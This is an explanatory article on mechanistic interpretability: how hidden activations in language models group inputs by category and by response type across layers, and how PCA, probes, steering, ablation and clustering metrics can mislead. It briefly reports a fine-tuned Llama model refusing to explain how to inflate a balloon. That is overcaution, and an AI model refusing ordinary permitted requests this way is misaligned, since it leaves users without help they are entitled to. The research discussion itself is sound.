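# How language models organise categories of input and response across their layers

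## What is a hidden activation, and what counts as a category in it?

Given a passage of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and a chatbot writes its replies by repeating that step. To compute these probabilities, the model uses long lists of numbers, called hidden activations, and revises them in a series of stages, called layers. A researcher who records these lists for a few hundred prompts and treats each list as a point in space often finds that the points form groups. Some groups correspond to properties of the text, such as its topic, its language, or whether it asks for something harmful. Others correspond to what the model is about to do, such as refuse. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, study which grouping appears at which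 layer and whether the model relies on it.

Researchers were analysing activations before today's models existed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that in 1991 Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to a small network's internal states as it processed a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019, many researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read grammar, meaning or sentence length from a layer's activations. They found many kinds of information there, but researchers still dispute what one may conclude from its presence.

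### From a prompt to the next token

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "The capital city of France is". A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the six words is one token. For each token, the model looks up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. In Gaperon-8B, the model that Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, d is 4,096. At this stage the vector for "is" reflects only the word itself and, in some models, its position in the sequence, so it contains no information about France.

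The vectors then pass through the layers, 32 of them in Gaperon-8B. Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, a design that processes text from left to right, and each of their layers has two parts: an attention block and a feed-forward block, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Neither block replaces a token's vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + feed-forward(l)

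Here h(l) is the token's hidden activation after layer l. The feed-forward block takes as its input the sum h(l−1) + attention(l), so it already has the attention block's contribution from the same layer. Applying the rule repeatedly, back to the embedding h(0), gives

h(l) = h(0) + the sum, over layers k = 1 to l, of attention(k) + feed-forward(k)

An activation is therefore a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream and notes that whatever a block adds stays in it until a later block cancels it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that the stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions.

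Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. For the token "is", a head multiplies the activation by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the activations of "is" and all earlier tokens by a second matrix to get keys. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the resulting scores, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights, one per token, that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the activation of "is". If "France" has a large weight, this adds information about France to the activation of "is".

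The feed-forward block processes each token separately. In its classic form, it computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. It expands the token's vector h into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function σ to each number, and maps the result back to d numbers. According to Barez and colleagues, these blocks often transform features and retrieve facts, so a link from France to Paris could plausibly be added here.

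After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's activation by the unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model selects "Paris", it adds that token to the text and starts on the next one.

The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that most models apply before each block. For a fixed input, normalisation is close to multiplying by a single number, plus operations that neighbouring matrices can absorb, so most papers omit it. A more serious limitation is that the equation describes the standard design but not every current model. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the residual stream into several parallel vectors with learned mixing between them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume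 a single stream and do not carry over directly.

Even in the standard case, one layer has several places to record a vector. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) uses six: the outputs of two normalisation steps, the output of each block, and the running total after each addition. "Hidden activation" means the running total after the feed-forward addition. Many papers call this the hidden state or the residual stream activation.

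### Why the token's position matters as well as the depth

In a decoder-only model, each token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones. The activation of "France" therefore cannot contain information from the later token "is" at any layer. Only the activation of "is" can contain information from all six tokens, so researchers usually use the last token's activation to represent the whole prompt.

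The last token's activation can carry information about the whole prompt, but nothing guarantees that it does. Before the first layer, it contains no information from the earlier tokens. The first layer can add information only from their embeddings, the second can draw on vectors that may already combine information from several tokens, and so on. A category that depends on how several words combine can therefore appear in the last token's activation only after some layers. To compare models of different sizes, researchers often give depth as a fraction of the total number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both count as halfway.

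Chat models wrap the user's request in a template whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply, so "the last token" can mean two positions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the last instruction token, which ends the user's request, from the last prompt token, which is the last of the template's closing tokens. Both come late enough to draw on the entire request. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last prompt token.

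The two positions also differ before the first layer. The last prompt token is the same template token in every conversation, so its initial vector is identical for all requests, apart from any positional information, and cannot reveal a request's category. The last instruction token depends on what the user typed last. If the harmful requests in a dataset tend to end in different words from the harmless ones, the two sets will differ at this position before any layer has run. A claim that a category appears at layer 10 therefore means little unless it specifies the token position.

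### Labels for the text and labels for the behaviour

An input category describes the text itself, such as whether it is in English or French, about chemistry or cooking, or harmful or harmless. Someone can assign it without running a model. A response type describes what a particular model does with the text, such as refusing, complying or answering "positive", so identifying it requires running that model.

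*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refusing the harmless question "How do I blow up a balloon?", with a warning to follow safety guidelines when handling balloons. The refusals in that version's training data opened with a stock apology and then gave a reason. A second version, trained on refusals that gave only the reason, explained how to inflate the balloon. The two versions gave different types of response to the same category of input. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite built from harmless prompts like this one (another is "kill a Python process"), offers lexical overfitting as an explanation for such refusals, in which the model reacts to alarming words rather than to what the user is asking.

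Cases like the balloon matter because the two labels match on nearly all ordinary data. A well-behaved model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. If a researcher collects only those and finds two groups of activations, the groups may reflect harm in the request or the coming refusal, and collecting more data of the same kind won't show which. Sentiment tasks have the same problem, because whenever the model classifies a film review correctly, its answer matches the review's sentiment. Researchers need items on which the labels differ to tell which label the activations follow.

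### Clusters, centroids and directions

Each activation consists of d numbers, so each prompt becomes a point in d-dimensional space. A cluster is a set of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Its centroid is their average, coordinate by coordinate. A direction is an arrow in the space, normally scaled to length one. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v is the dot product h·v, which measures how far along the arrow the point lies.

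As a two-dimensional example, suppose three harmful requests have activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three harmless ones have (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3). The centroids are (5, 2) and (1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference in means, (4, 0), which points along the first axis. A new request at (4, 5) has projection 4 on that axis, which puts it on the harmful side of the midpoint between the centroids, 3.

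Whether an activation "falls in" a cluster always depends on the measure chosen. Zhao and colleagues assign an activation to the centroid with which it has the higher cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors measured from the origin. The point (4, 5) has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the harmful centroid and 0.98 with the harmless one, so the same request now counts as harmless.

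Single coordinates in the residual stream rarely deserve attention, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Any meaning therefore attaches to directions rather than to individual coordinates. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, with well-documented exceptions. They also describe the superposition hypothesis, according to which models encode many more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a projection onto one picks up traces of others.

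### Three ways to examine a layer

The logit lens applies the unembedding, which normally acts only after the last layer, to the activation at an intermediate layer. This ranks the possible next tokens as though the model had stopped at that layer.

Steering changes the activation h at a chosen layer and position to h + αv while the model runs. The vector v is commonly a difference in means, and α sets the strength. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the parameters stay fixed and the remaining layers process the altered activation, so any change in the output is due to the added vector.

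Ablation removes part of a model's computation during a run. Researchers can replace a component's output with zeros, an average or the output from another prompt. They can also remove a single direction v, of length one, from an activation h by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. If the behaviour disappears, the removed part was necessary for it under those conditions.

### Readable, computed, used

Suppose harmful and harmless requests form two clean clusters at layer 14. Three different claims are now within reach, and they need different evidence.

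The weakest claim is that the category can be read from layer 14. This is true if a simple rule fitted to that layer's activations also sorts new prompts correctly. The claim covers only the activations and the researcher's rule, not what the rest of the network does. Rai and colleagues caution that evidence from the logit lens is also correlational. In some models, the lens's output at early layers is unreliable because training fits the unembedding only to final-layer activations.

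Saying that layer 14 computed the category is a stronger claim than saying the category is present there. Activations are running totals, so the information may have been added at layer 3 and persisted, or an attention head may have copied it from another token where an earlier layer had computed it. Testing the claim means examining both what layer 14 itself added, h(14) − h(13), and everything it had available as input. Even then, the prompt fixes the category from the start, so a layer can at most put that information in a form that a simple rule can detect.

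The third claim is that the model uses the category there, meaning that later components respond to it in this activation and the output depends on that response. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses that information a probe can decode need not be responsible for behaviour. One example follows from the architecture alone. After the last layer, no attention remains to move information between tokens, so the final activation at the last instruction token has no effect on the reply when template tokens follow it, even if it cleanly separates harmful from harmless instructions. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a paper on image transformers, describes activations that influence the output although probes recover little from them.

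Evidence that the model uses a category has to come from interventions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes steering as a test of whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation as a test of whether it is necessary. Neither test alone shows that the model uses the direction at a particular layer and token. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to an added vector, but they might not respond at the strengths that occur in normal runs. Ablating a direction at every layer shows that it matters somewhere in the network, but not where. Ablating it at one layer and one token may change nothing, because attention later copies the same information from another token. A crude ablation can also push activations outside the range that occurred in training, which may be enough to break the behaviour. One check is to ablate a random direction for comparison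 and see whether the behaviour survives.

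## How does principal component analysis show categories, and when does it miss them?

Researchers often plot activations to find a direction to intervene on. An activation may have 4,096 coordinates, so they must choose two directions to use as the plot's axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the two along which the activations vary most. Whether those directions also separate harmful requests from harmless ones depends on what else varies in the data.

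### The calculation

A researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs N prompts through the model and records one activation per prompt, h₁ to h_N. The next step is centring, which means computing the average activation μ and subtracting it from each one. The centred activations give the covariance matrix:

C = (1/N) × the sum, over prompts i = 1 to N, of (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so C is a table with d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.

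For any direction v of length one, vᵀCv is the variance of the activations' projections onto v. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are eigenvectors of C, which means that multiplying one by C can change its length but not its direction (Cv = λv). The eigenvalue λ equals the variance along v. A component's explained variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

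To draw the plot, the researcher computes (hᵢ − μ)·v₁ and (hᵢ − μ)·v₂ for each prompt and uses the two numbers as coordinates. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure with the next layer's activations.

Principal component analysis does not use the category labels. The researcher adds them afterwards by colouring the points, and could colour the same plot by topic, by harmfulness or by whether the model refused, and the points' positions would not change.

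The six two-dimensional activations from the earlier example are (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3) for harmless ones. Their average is (3, 2). The two coordinates have variances of 4.67 and 0.67, and the off-diagonal entry of C is −0.17. The first component is (0.999, −0.042) and explains 88% of the variance. It is almost parallel to the difference in means, (4, 0), although the calculation didn't use the labels.

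### How far apart must two categories be?

PCA found the category in that example because the gap between the two groups was the largest source of variation. The general condition follows from a short derivation. Suppose half the prompts belong to each category, and write δ for the difference in means. The overall average μ lies midway between the centroids, so these sit at μ + δ/2 and μ − δ/2. Each activation is its category's centroid plus a remainder e, and within each category the remainders average to zero. A centred activation is therefore ±δ/2 + e. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives ¼δδᵀ for either sign, plus eeᵀ, plus cross terms that average to zero. Hence

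C = W + ¼δδᵀ

where W, the within-class covariance, is the average of the two categories' own covariance matrices. In the six-point example, ¼δδᵀ adds 4 to the variance of the first coordinate and nothing to the second. The within-class variance of the first coordinate is 0.67, and the sum is the 4.67 found above.

If two categories have means 4 apart and a within-class variance of 1 along the line joining them, the total variance along that line is 1 + 4²/4 = 5. If an unrelated property, such as the topic of the request, varies along a perpendicular direction with variance 9, PCA ranks topic first and the category second. The categories are still just as distinct. Each mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint, so a boundary there classifies 97.7% of prompts correctly if each category is normally distributed.

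If the unrelated variance drops to 3 at the next layer and nothing else changes, the category becomes the first component, and its explained variance rises from 36% to 63%, counting only these two directions. The same boundary correctly classifies 97.7% of prompts at both layers. But someone who plotted only the first component would see the two colours mixed at one layer and cleanly split at the next, and might wrongly conclude that the model first separates the category at the later layer.

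Between those two cases, the unrelated variance equals 5, the same as the variance along the category direction. PCA can then return any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane, including the two diagonals. Along a diagonal, the means are only 2.8 apart and the within-class variance is 3, so a midpoint boundary on either component alone classifies just 79% correctly. The two components together still contain the whole separation. A category can therefore seem to blur for a layer or two simply because the variance along its direction is rising above or falling below the variance along another.

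The mix of prompts also matters. If a share p of them belongs to one category, the factor ¼ becomes p(1 − p). With one harmful request in ten, this factor is 0.09, so the same gap adds just over a third as much variance as in a balanced set. A researcher can therefore lower a category's rank among the components by adding harmless prompts, without changing the model. If the prompts all share a topic, length and style, little besides the category varies, and it is likely to come first.

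The first principal component reportedly coincides with the refusal direction after some layer of a chat model. This may be because the gap between the categories grew there, or because the competing variation shrank. A property can also be important in a model while ranking very low among the components. For example, the directions for what a model could put into words reportedly carry little of the variance.

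### Categories that two axes cannot show

The centroids of two categories differ along a single line, but those of K categories can differ along as many as K − 1 perpendicular directions. If the centroids of four topics are all equally far apart, they form a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. A two-dimensional plot must flatten it, so two of the topics may overlap in the plot even though their centroids are as far apart as any others.

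PCA can also miss the difference between two categories when their centroids coincide, as when one category forms a tight ball and the other a shell around it. Then δ is zero and the term ¼δδᵀ vanishes, so the derivation gives no reason to expect PCA to favour directions that separate the two.

Small samples can also hide a category. After centring, 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, however many coordinates each activation has, and chance exaggerates the variance along some of them. Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates, with a within-class variance of 1 in every direction and an overall variance of 5 along the category direction. With 200 prompts, chance alone would produce a leading component with a measured variance of about 31. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the first component begins to align with the category only with more than about 256 prompts.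 Real activations concentrate their variance in far fewer directions, so this threshold will differ in practice. Still, the absence of clusters in a few dozen prompts is weak evidence that a layer lacks the category.

### A category that changes rank

A speech model provides a real case of a category moving between components. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, study models that listen and speak at the same time, chiefly PersonaPlex. These models process sound in timesteps of roughly 0.08 seconds. At each timestep, the researchers applied the logit lens to intermediate layers to measure the probability assigned to the model's own output and the probability assigned to the user's next sound. They labelled a timestep "generative" if only the first probability passed a threshold, and "perceptive" if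 only the second did.

In Chang and colleagues' PCA plots, the generative and perceptive timesteps form separate clusters at most layers. The clusters are separated along the first component in shallower layers and along the second in deeper ones. Chang and colleagues suggest, as a possible interpretation, that shallow layers vary mostly in surface features or in features specific to speech or text, whereas deeper layers vary more in content, which the first component then captures. By the derivation above, the same change could also occur if the variation in content stayed the same while the gap between the two states narrowed. The plots don't give the variances or the size of the gap at each layer, which are needed to decide between these explanations.

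The clusters may also look cleaner than the full data would, because the labels come from the model's own activations, averaged over layers 12 to 24, and timesteps that passed both thresholds or neither got no label.

The difference in means between the two states was still useful for steering the model. When a user interrupts PersonaPlex in mid-answer, the model often misses the user's first word. Chang and colleagues built 100 spoken questions that depend on that word, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex answered 49% correctly when it was silent beforehand and 28% when the question interrupted it. The researchers then added the vector from the generative average to the perceptive average at layer 23 for three timesteps, with decreasing strength, and the score with interruption rose to 45%. They chose the layer and strength by trying several on the same questions,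 so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Moshi, a second model, fell from 43% to 22% with interruption and recovered to 34% with steering. The researchers computed the vector from labelled averages, so the method did not depend on whether the states differed along the first or second component.

### One component with 93% of the variance

In most language models examined with all tokens pooled, one component explains far more of the variance than any other in the middle layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives figures for every layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers, numbered from 0. The figures are based on 65,705 activations from 88 articles, one per token rather than one per prompt.

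| Place in Pythia-160M | Variance explained by first component | By second component |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 2.2% |

In three untrained copies of the model with random parameters, the first component explained between 3.7% and 5.0% of the variance at every layer, so its dominance in the trained model depends on training.

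Explained variance is a share of the total variance, and here one very large term inflates the total, so the table does not show that nearly everything in the activations lies on a single line by layer 3. Between layer 0 and layer 3, the second component's share of the total falls to a fifth of its earlier value, but its share of the variance outside the first component more than doubles, from 4.7% to 11%.

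The first component has little to do with what the text is about. Delisle and Tan trained probes on four standard datasets labelled by news topic, emotion or review sentiment. The probes used middle-layer activations averaged over the first 64 tokens of each text. For Pythia-160M, probes on the full activations reached an average accuracy of 79.2%, and removing the first component left this unchanged. Probes on the first component alone reached 38.6%, where guessing would score about 35% if every label were equally common. The seven other models they tested showed the same pattern.

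### What massive activations are and how much they explain

The source is probably massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token of the text. Early feed-forward blocks in trained transformers produce them. According to earlier work that Delisle and Tan summarise, these values hardly depend on the input and are connected with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large attention weights from many others.

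The formula for unequal categories explains why the few tokens with massive activations have such a large effect on the variance. They are in effect a very small category separated from the other tokens by a large gap. If one token in every 128 lies 100 units away from all the others, it contributes p(1 − p) × 100² ≈ 78 to the variance along that direction, where p = 1/128, compared with a total of 5 for the category in the earlier example.

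If these tokens cause the dominance, leaving them out should remove it. Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component at the middle layer of several models without the first position of each passage, and then without any special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text.

| Model | First component, all tokens | Without first position | Without special tokens as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
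| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the first token accounts for nearly all of the dominance. In Gemma, special tokens account for most of it. In Pythia and Qwen, the dominance remains when both are excluded, so either it has another cause or the massive activations also occur at ordinary tokens later in the text.

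In the Qwen family, there is good evidence that a few unusually long activation vectors account for most of the first principal component's share of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations that were more than five times as long as the median. The first component's share then fell from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7 and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18.

The evidence for Pythia-160M is less direct. When Delisle and Tan cut text into full 128-token passages, the first component explained 88% of the variance at layer 6, compared with 67% for 512-token passages and 33% for 2,049-token passages. A few extreme tokens near the start of each passage would produce this pattern, because longer passages dilute them. The 92.7% at layer 3 therefore depends partly on how the researchers cut up the text.

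The depth at which the component appears also fits. Its share jumps from 59% to 93% across layer 3, and layer 3's feed-forward block is one of the two earlier blocks with the largest output along layer 6's first component. When Delisle and Tan deleted that part of the block's output, the model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 3.98 to 4.75. Deleting a random direction left it at 3.98. Restoring the component's original value at layer 6 lowered the loss only to 4.52, so most of the damage came from the layers in between or could not be undone by then. The first component therefore strongly affects the model's predictions, although a probe can hardly detect topic or sentiment from it.

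After the final normalisation, the share drops to 6.0%. Normalisation rescales each token's vector separately, so a very long vector no longer outweighs the others. The rise from 45% at layer 10 to 64% at layer 11 is not as easily explained. The pattern is also not exactly the same in larger models of the family. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component explains 93% of the variance at layer 12 of 24 but only 11% at the last layer, before normalisation.

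Collecting one activation per prompt, at the last prompt token, avoids most of this problem. Massive activations rarely occur at that token, and centring removes any large value that is the same for every prompt. Averaging over all the tokens of a prompt, another common way to get one vector, can bring the problem back. A value of 100 at the first token adds 10 to the average of a ten-token prompt and 5 to that of a twenty-token prompt, so the first component may separate prompts by length.

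Rules of thumb about explained variance are unreliable for the same reason. When all tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B are pooled, the first component alone covers at least 99% of the variance, so a 99% cutoff would discard every other component. Yet probes on the four labelled datasets scored 39% using only that component and 86% using everything else. Delisle and Tan found the same problem in sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions. Theirs explained 99.96% of the total variance in Qwen-2.5-7B but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the first component.

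### Comparing one layer with the next

PCA computes new axes at each layer, so plots from different layers don't show the activations moving through a fixed space. Points can shift from one plot to the next because the axes changed, as well as because the activations did.

The sign of a component is arbitrary. If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, with the same variance, and the software returns one or the other for numerical reasons. A harmful cluster that appears on the left of the plot at layer 12 and on the right at layer 13 may therefore not have moved. The numbering can also change between layers, because components are numbered by the order of their variances. The first component at layer 12 may be the second at layer 13, and where two variances are close, each new component may be a mixture of two old ones.

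Each block in a model adds its output to a running total, so the layers share the same coordinates and researchers can compare component directions across them. If two components from adjacent layers match, the absolute value of the cosine between them is near 1, whatever their signs and ranks. Researchers can also pool the activations of all layers, run PCA once and project every layer onto the same axes, so that a point moves in the plot only if its activation has changed.

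Using one shared basis for all layers can favour differences between layers over categories that appear in only a few of them. Pooling equally many activations from each layer gives a covariance matrix that is the average of the layers' own matrices plus the covariance of the layers' mean activations. Activations change a great deal with depth, so the leading components may mainly separate early layers from late ones. A category present in only one layer of 32 contributes a thirty-second of its variance to the pool, so the gap that added 4 to the variance at its own layer adds only about 0.13. Subtracting each layer's mean before pooling removes the differences between layer means but doesn't increase the category's contribution.

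Ning and colleagues used a shared basis for GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, with passages from books published before 1919. The average length of an activation grows with depth in both models and jumps in the last block, so the late layers dominated a direct analysis. After the researchers scaled every activation to length one and left out the initial token, the plots showed an orderly progression from layer to layer. To keep the plots legible, they projected averages over either all passages or all positions. A plot of averages over passages cannot show categories of passage, because averaging removes the differences between passages.

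They also skipped centring to keep the origin in place. Without centring, PCA uses C + μμᵀ instead of the covariance matrix C, where μ is the average activation. If μ lies 10 units from the origin, the extra term adds 100 along that direction, and the first component will point roughly towards μ. Its "explained variance" then mostly measures how far the whole cloud of activations is from the origin, which doesn't help tell prompts apart.

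### Structure that has nothing to do with the category

Even without massive activations, much of the variation in a layer concerns the mechanics of text. Delisle and Tan removed the first component from Pythia-160M's layer-6 activations and fitted linear formulas to predict two properties of a token from what was left. The formulas explained 88% of the variation in the logarithm of the token's position in the passage and 92% in the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text.

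Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, located some of the directions that track position in Gemma 2 2B. They took the sparse-autoencoder directions that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and projected activations from 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens onto them. They then compared the projections with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input, and counted a direction as tracking position if the absolute rank correlation was above 0.4. Directions that track the place in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track the distance from the start of the input occur throughout the model. The paragraph directions didn't respond to artificially inserted line breaks, which suggests that they follow real paragraph boundaries and not just the line-break character.

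In the plots by Ning and colleagues, position produces shapes that are easy to mistake for something more meaningful. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and these vectors form a kind of helix. After the researchers averaged over passages and layers, the helix was visible in every pairing of the first six components. LLaMA encodes position only inside its attention heads. Its early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud, and this pattern appears only in the leading components. It might come from the position encoding, or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the number of earlier tokens grows, but the plots don't show which. When Ning and colleagues plotted each block's output separately instead of the running total, attention and feed-forward outputs fell into distinct regions in the middle layers of both models, so those clusters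 reflect which part of the network produced the vector, regardless of the text's subject.

The choice of token position determines how much token frequency and distance from the start of the input can affect a principal component analysis of prompts. At the last prompt token, the template fixes the token's frequency, but its distance from the start still varies with the length of the request. At the last instruction token, both can vary. If the prompts differ widely in length, a leading component may reflect length, and if the harmful prompts in the dataset happen to be longer, they will separate from the harmless ones along that component.

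### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve and distort

PCA can only project points onto straight axes. Two popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbouring points together instead. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves the points on the page until the probabilities there match as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph and searches for a two-dimensional layout that fits the graph. Neither method uses the category labels.

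Both methods are good at keeping neighbouring points close together in the plot. They can therefore reveal a cluster that is curved, or one that differs from its surroundings along a dozen directions at once, where a plot of two principal components might show a single blob. Most other features of the plot are unreliable. The distances between clusters and their relative sizes and densities need not match the original space, and all of them depend on the settings. With few neighbours per point, either method can split a continuous cloud of points into separate clusters.

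Ning and colleagues chose UMAP over t-SNE because they thought it keeps more of the large-scale arrangement. How much either method keeps depends partly on the points' starting positions. They measured closeness by angle rather than by ordinary distance, so activations of extreme length could not distort the picture. They went back to PCA for the shapes that token position produces, because they held that UMAP does not meaningfully preserve geometric shapes.

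Neighbour-based methods such as t-SNE and UMAP share PCA's difficulty with unrelated variation. If the two categories with means 4 apart also vary along 100 unrelated directions, each with variance 9, the average squared distance between two prompts of the same category is 2 × (1 + 900) = 1,802. Between prompts of different categories it is 16 more, or 1,818. Because the difference is less than 1%, a prompt's nearest neighbours are almost as likely to come from the other category as from its own, and neither method would separate the two. A flat boundary in the right place still classifies 97.7% of the prompts correctly.

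A principal component is also a vector in the model's activation space, so a researcher can add it to an activation or remove it. Because the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot do not correspond to vectors in that space, a researcher who finds clusters in such a plot has to return to the original activations, for instance to compute a difference in means, before testing whether the model uses the distinction between those clusters.

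## How else is separation measured, and when is it an artefact?

Principal component analysis ignores category labels, so a component that separates two categories can rank low even when the separation is clear. Researchers therefore also use measures that take the labels into account, which can detect separations that plots of the top components miss. But with a few hundred prompts and thousands of coordinates, some of these measures will also find a perfect separation between categories assigned at random.

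### Directions and boundaries

The simplest measure is the difference in means, δ, with a boundary at the midpoint between the two centroids. This rule needs no training, but it doesn't account for how the activations scatter around the centroids. Suppose the means differ by 2 along the first coordinate and are equal along the second. Within each category, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If both categories follow a normal distribution, the midpoint rule classifies 84% of prompts correctly. A tilted boundary, which uses the second coordinate to cancel the shared scatter, classifies 99% correctly.

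Fisher's ratio takes the scatter into account. For a direction v, it divides the squared gap between the projected means by the within-class variance of the projections:

F(v) = (v·δ)² / (vᵀWv)

W is the within-class covariance from the earlier derivation. In the example, the ratio is 4 along δ and 21 along the best direction, W⁻¹δ. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) classifies prompts along that best direction. If the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best flat boundary has accuracy Φ(√F/2), where F is the largest ratio and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. W is hard to estimate. With 4,096 coordinates, it has more than eight million distinct entries, and with fewer prompts than coordinates, the estimate has no inverse, so researchers first have to simplify it or reduce the number of coordinates.

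A linear probe assumes nothing about the shape of the categories. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which computes a probability σ(w·h + b) from an activation h, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels, and the researcher reports accuracy on prompts not used in training. A probe can detect a category even along a direction with very little variance. It can't separate a category that forms a ball from one that forms a shell around it, because no flat boundary divides them, and it can't rank two layers if it reaches 100% accuracy on both. It will also use anything that correlates with the label, such as a question mark that appears in only one of the two sets of prompts.

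Many boundaries may separate the same two sets. A support vector machine finds the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the categories. If w and b are scaled so that w·h + b is +1 and −1 at the nearest points on either side, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide. A "soft" version allows some points inside the strip or on the wrong side, but penalises them. In the earlier six-point example, the harmful request at (4, 1) and the harmless one at (2, 1) determine the boundary, which lies at 3 on the first axis. Moving the harmful request at (6, 2) to (60, 2) doesn't change that boundary, but it moves the midpoint between the centroids from 3 to 12, which puts the other two harmful requests on the harmless side. The margin can still distinguish two layers that both reach 100% accuracy, but its width depends on a handful of prompts and on the overall scale of the activations.

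### How tightly the categories cluster

Other measures describe how the points are arranged rather than how well a boundary separates them. The distance between class centroids is hard to compare across layers because activation vectors tend to get longer with depth. Dividing this distance by the within-class spread (the typical distance of an activation from its own class's centroid) removes the effect of scale. For a single coordinate, statisticians call this ratio Cohen's d.

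The silhouette score compares each activation with its neighbours. Let a be its average distance to the others in its own category and b its average distance to those in the nearest other category. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average silhouette score over all activations is near 1 for tight, distant clusters, near 0 for overlapping ones, and negative if most activations lie closer to another category than to their own.

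Effective dimension estimates how many directions the variance of the activations is spread over, without using category labels. A common version squares the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their squares. The result is k if the variance is spread equally over k directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. A low value can mean that one category distinction accounts for most of the variance, or that massive activations do. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) proposed a wider set of metrics for the quality of a layer's activations, drawing partly on information theory, and found that intermediate layers often work better than the last one for downstream tasks.

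These measures can rank the same two layers in opposite orders. Suppose that at layer 10 the means of two equally common categories are 4 apart, and the variance within each category is 1 along the line joining the means and 9 along each of 11 other directions. At layer 20 the means are 6 apart, and the variance within each category is 4 along the line and 1 along each of 5 other directions.

| Measure | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
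|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 4 | 6 |
| Centroid distance divided by within-class spread | 0.4 | 2 |
| Silhouette score | about 0.04 | about 0.4 |
| Largest Fisher's ratio | 16 | 9 |
| Accuracy of the best flat boundary | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| Effective dimension | 11.8 | 1.9 |

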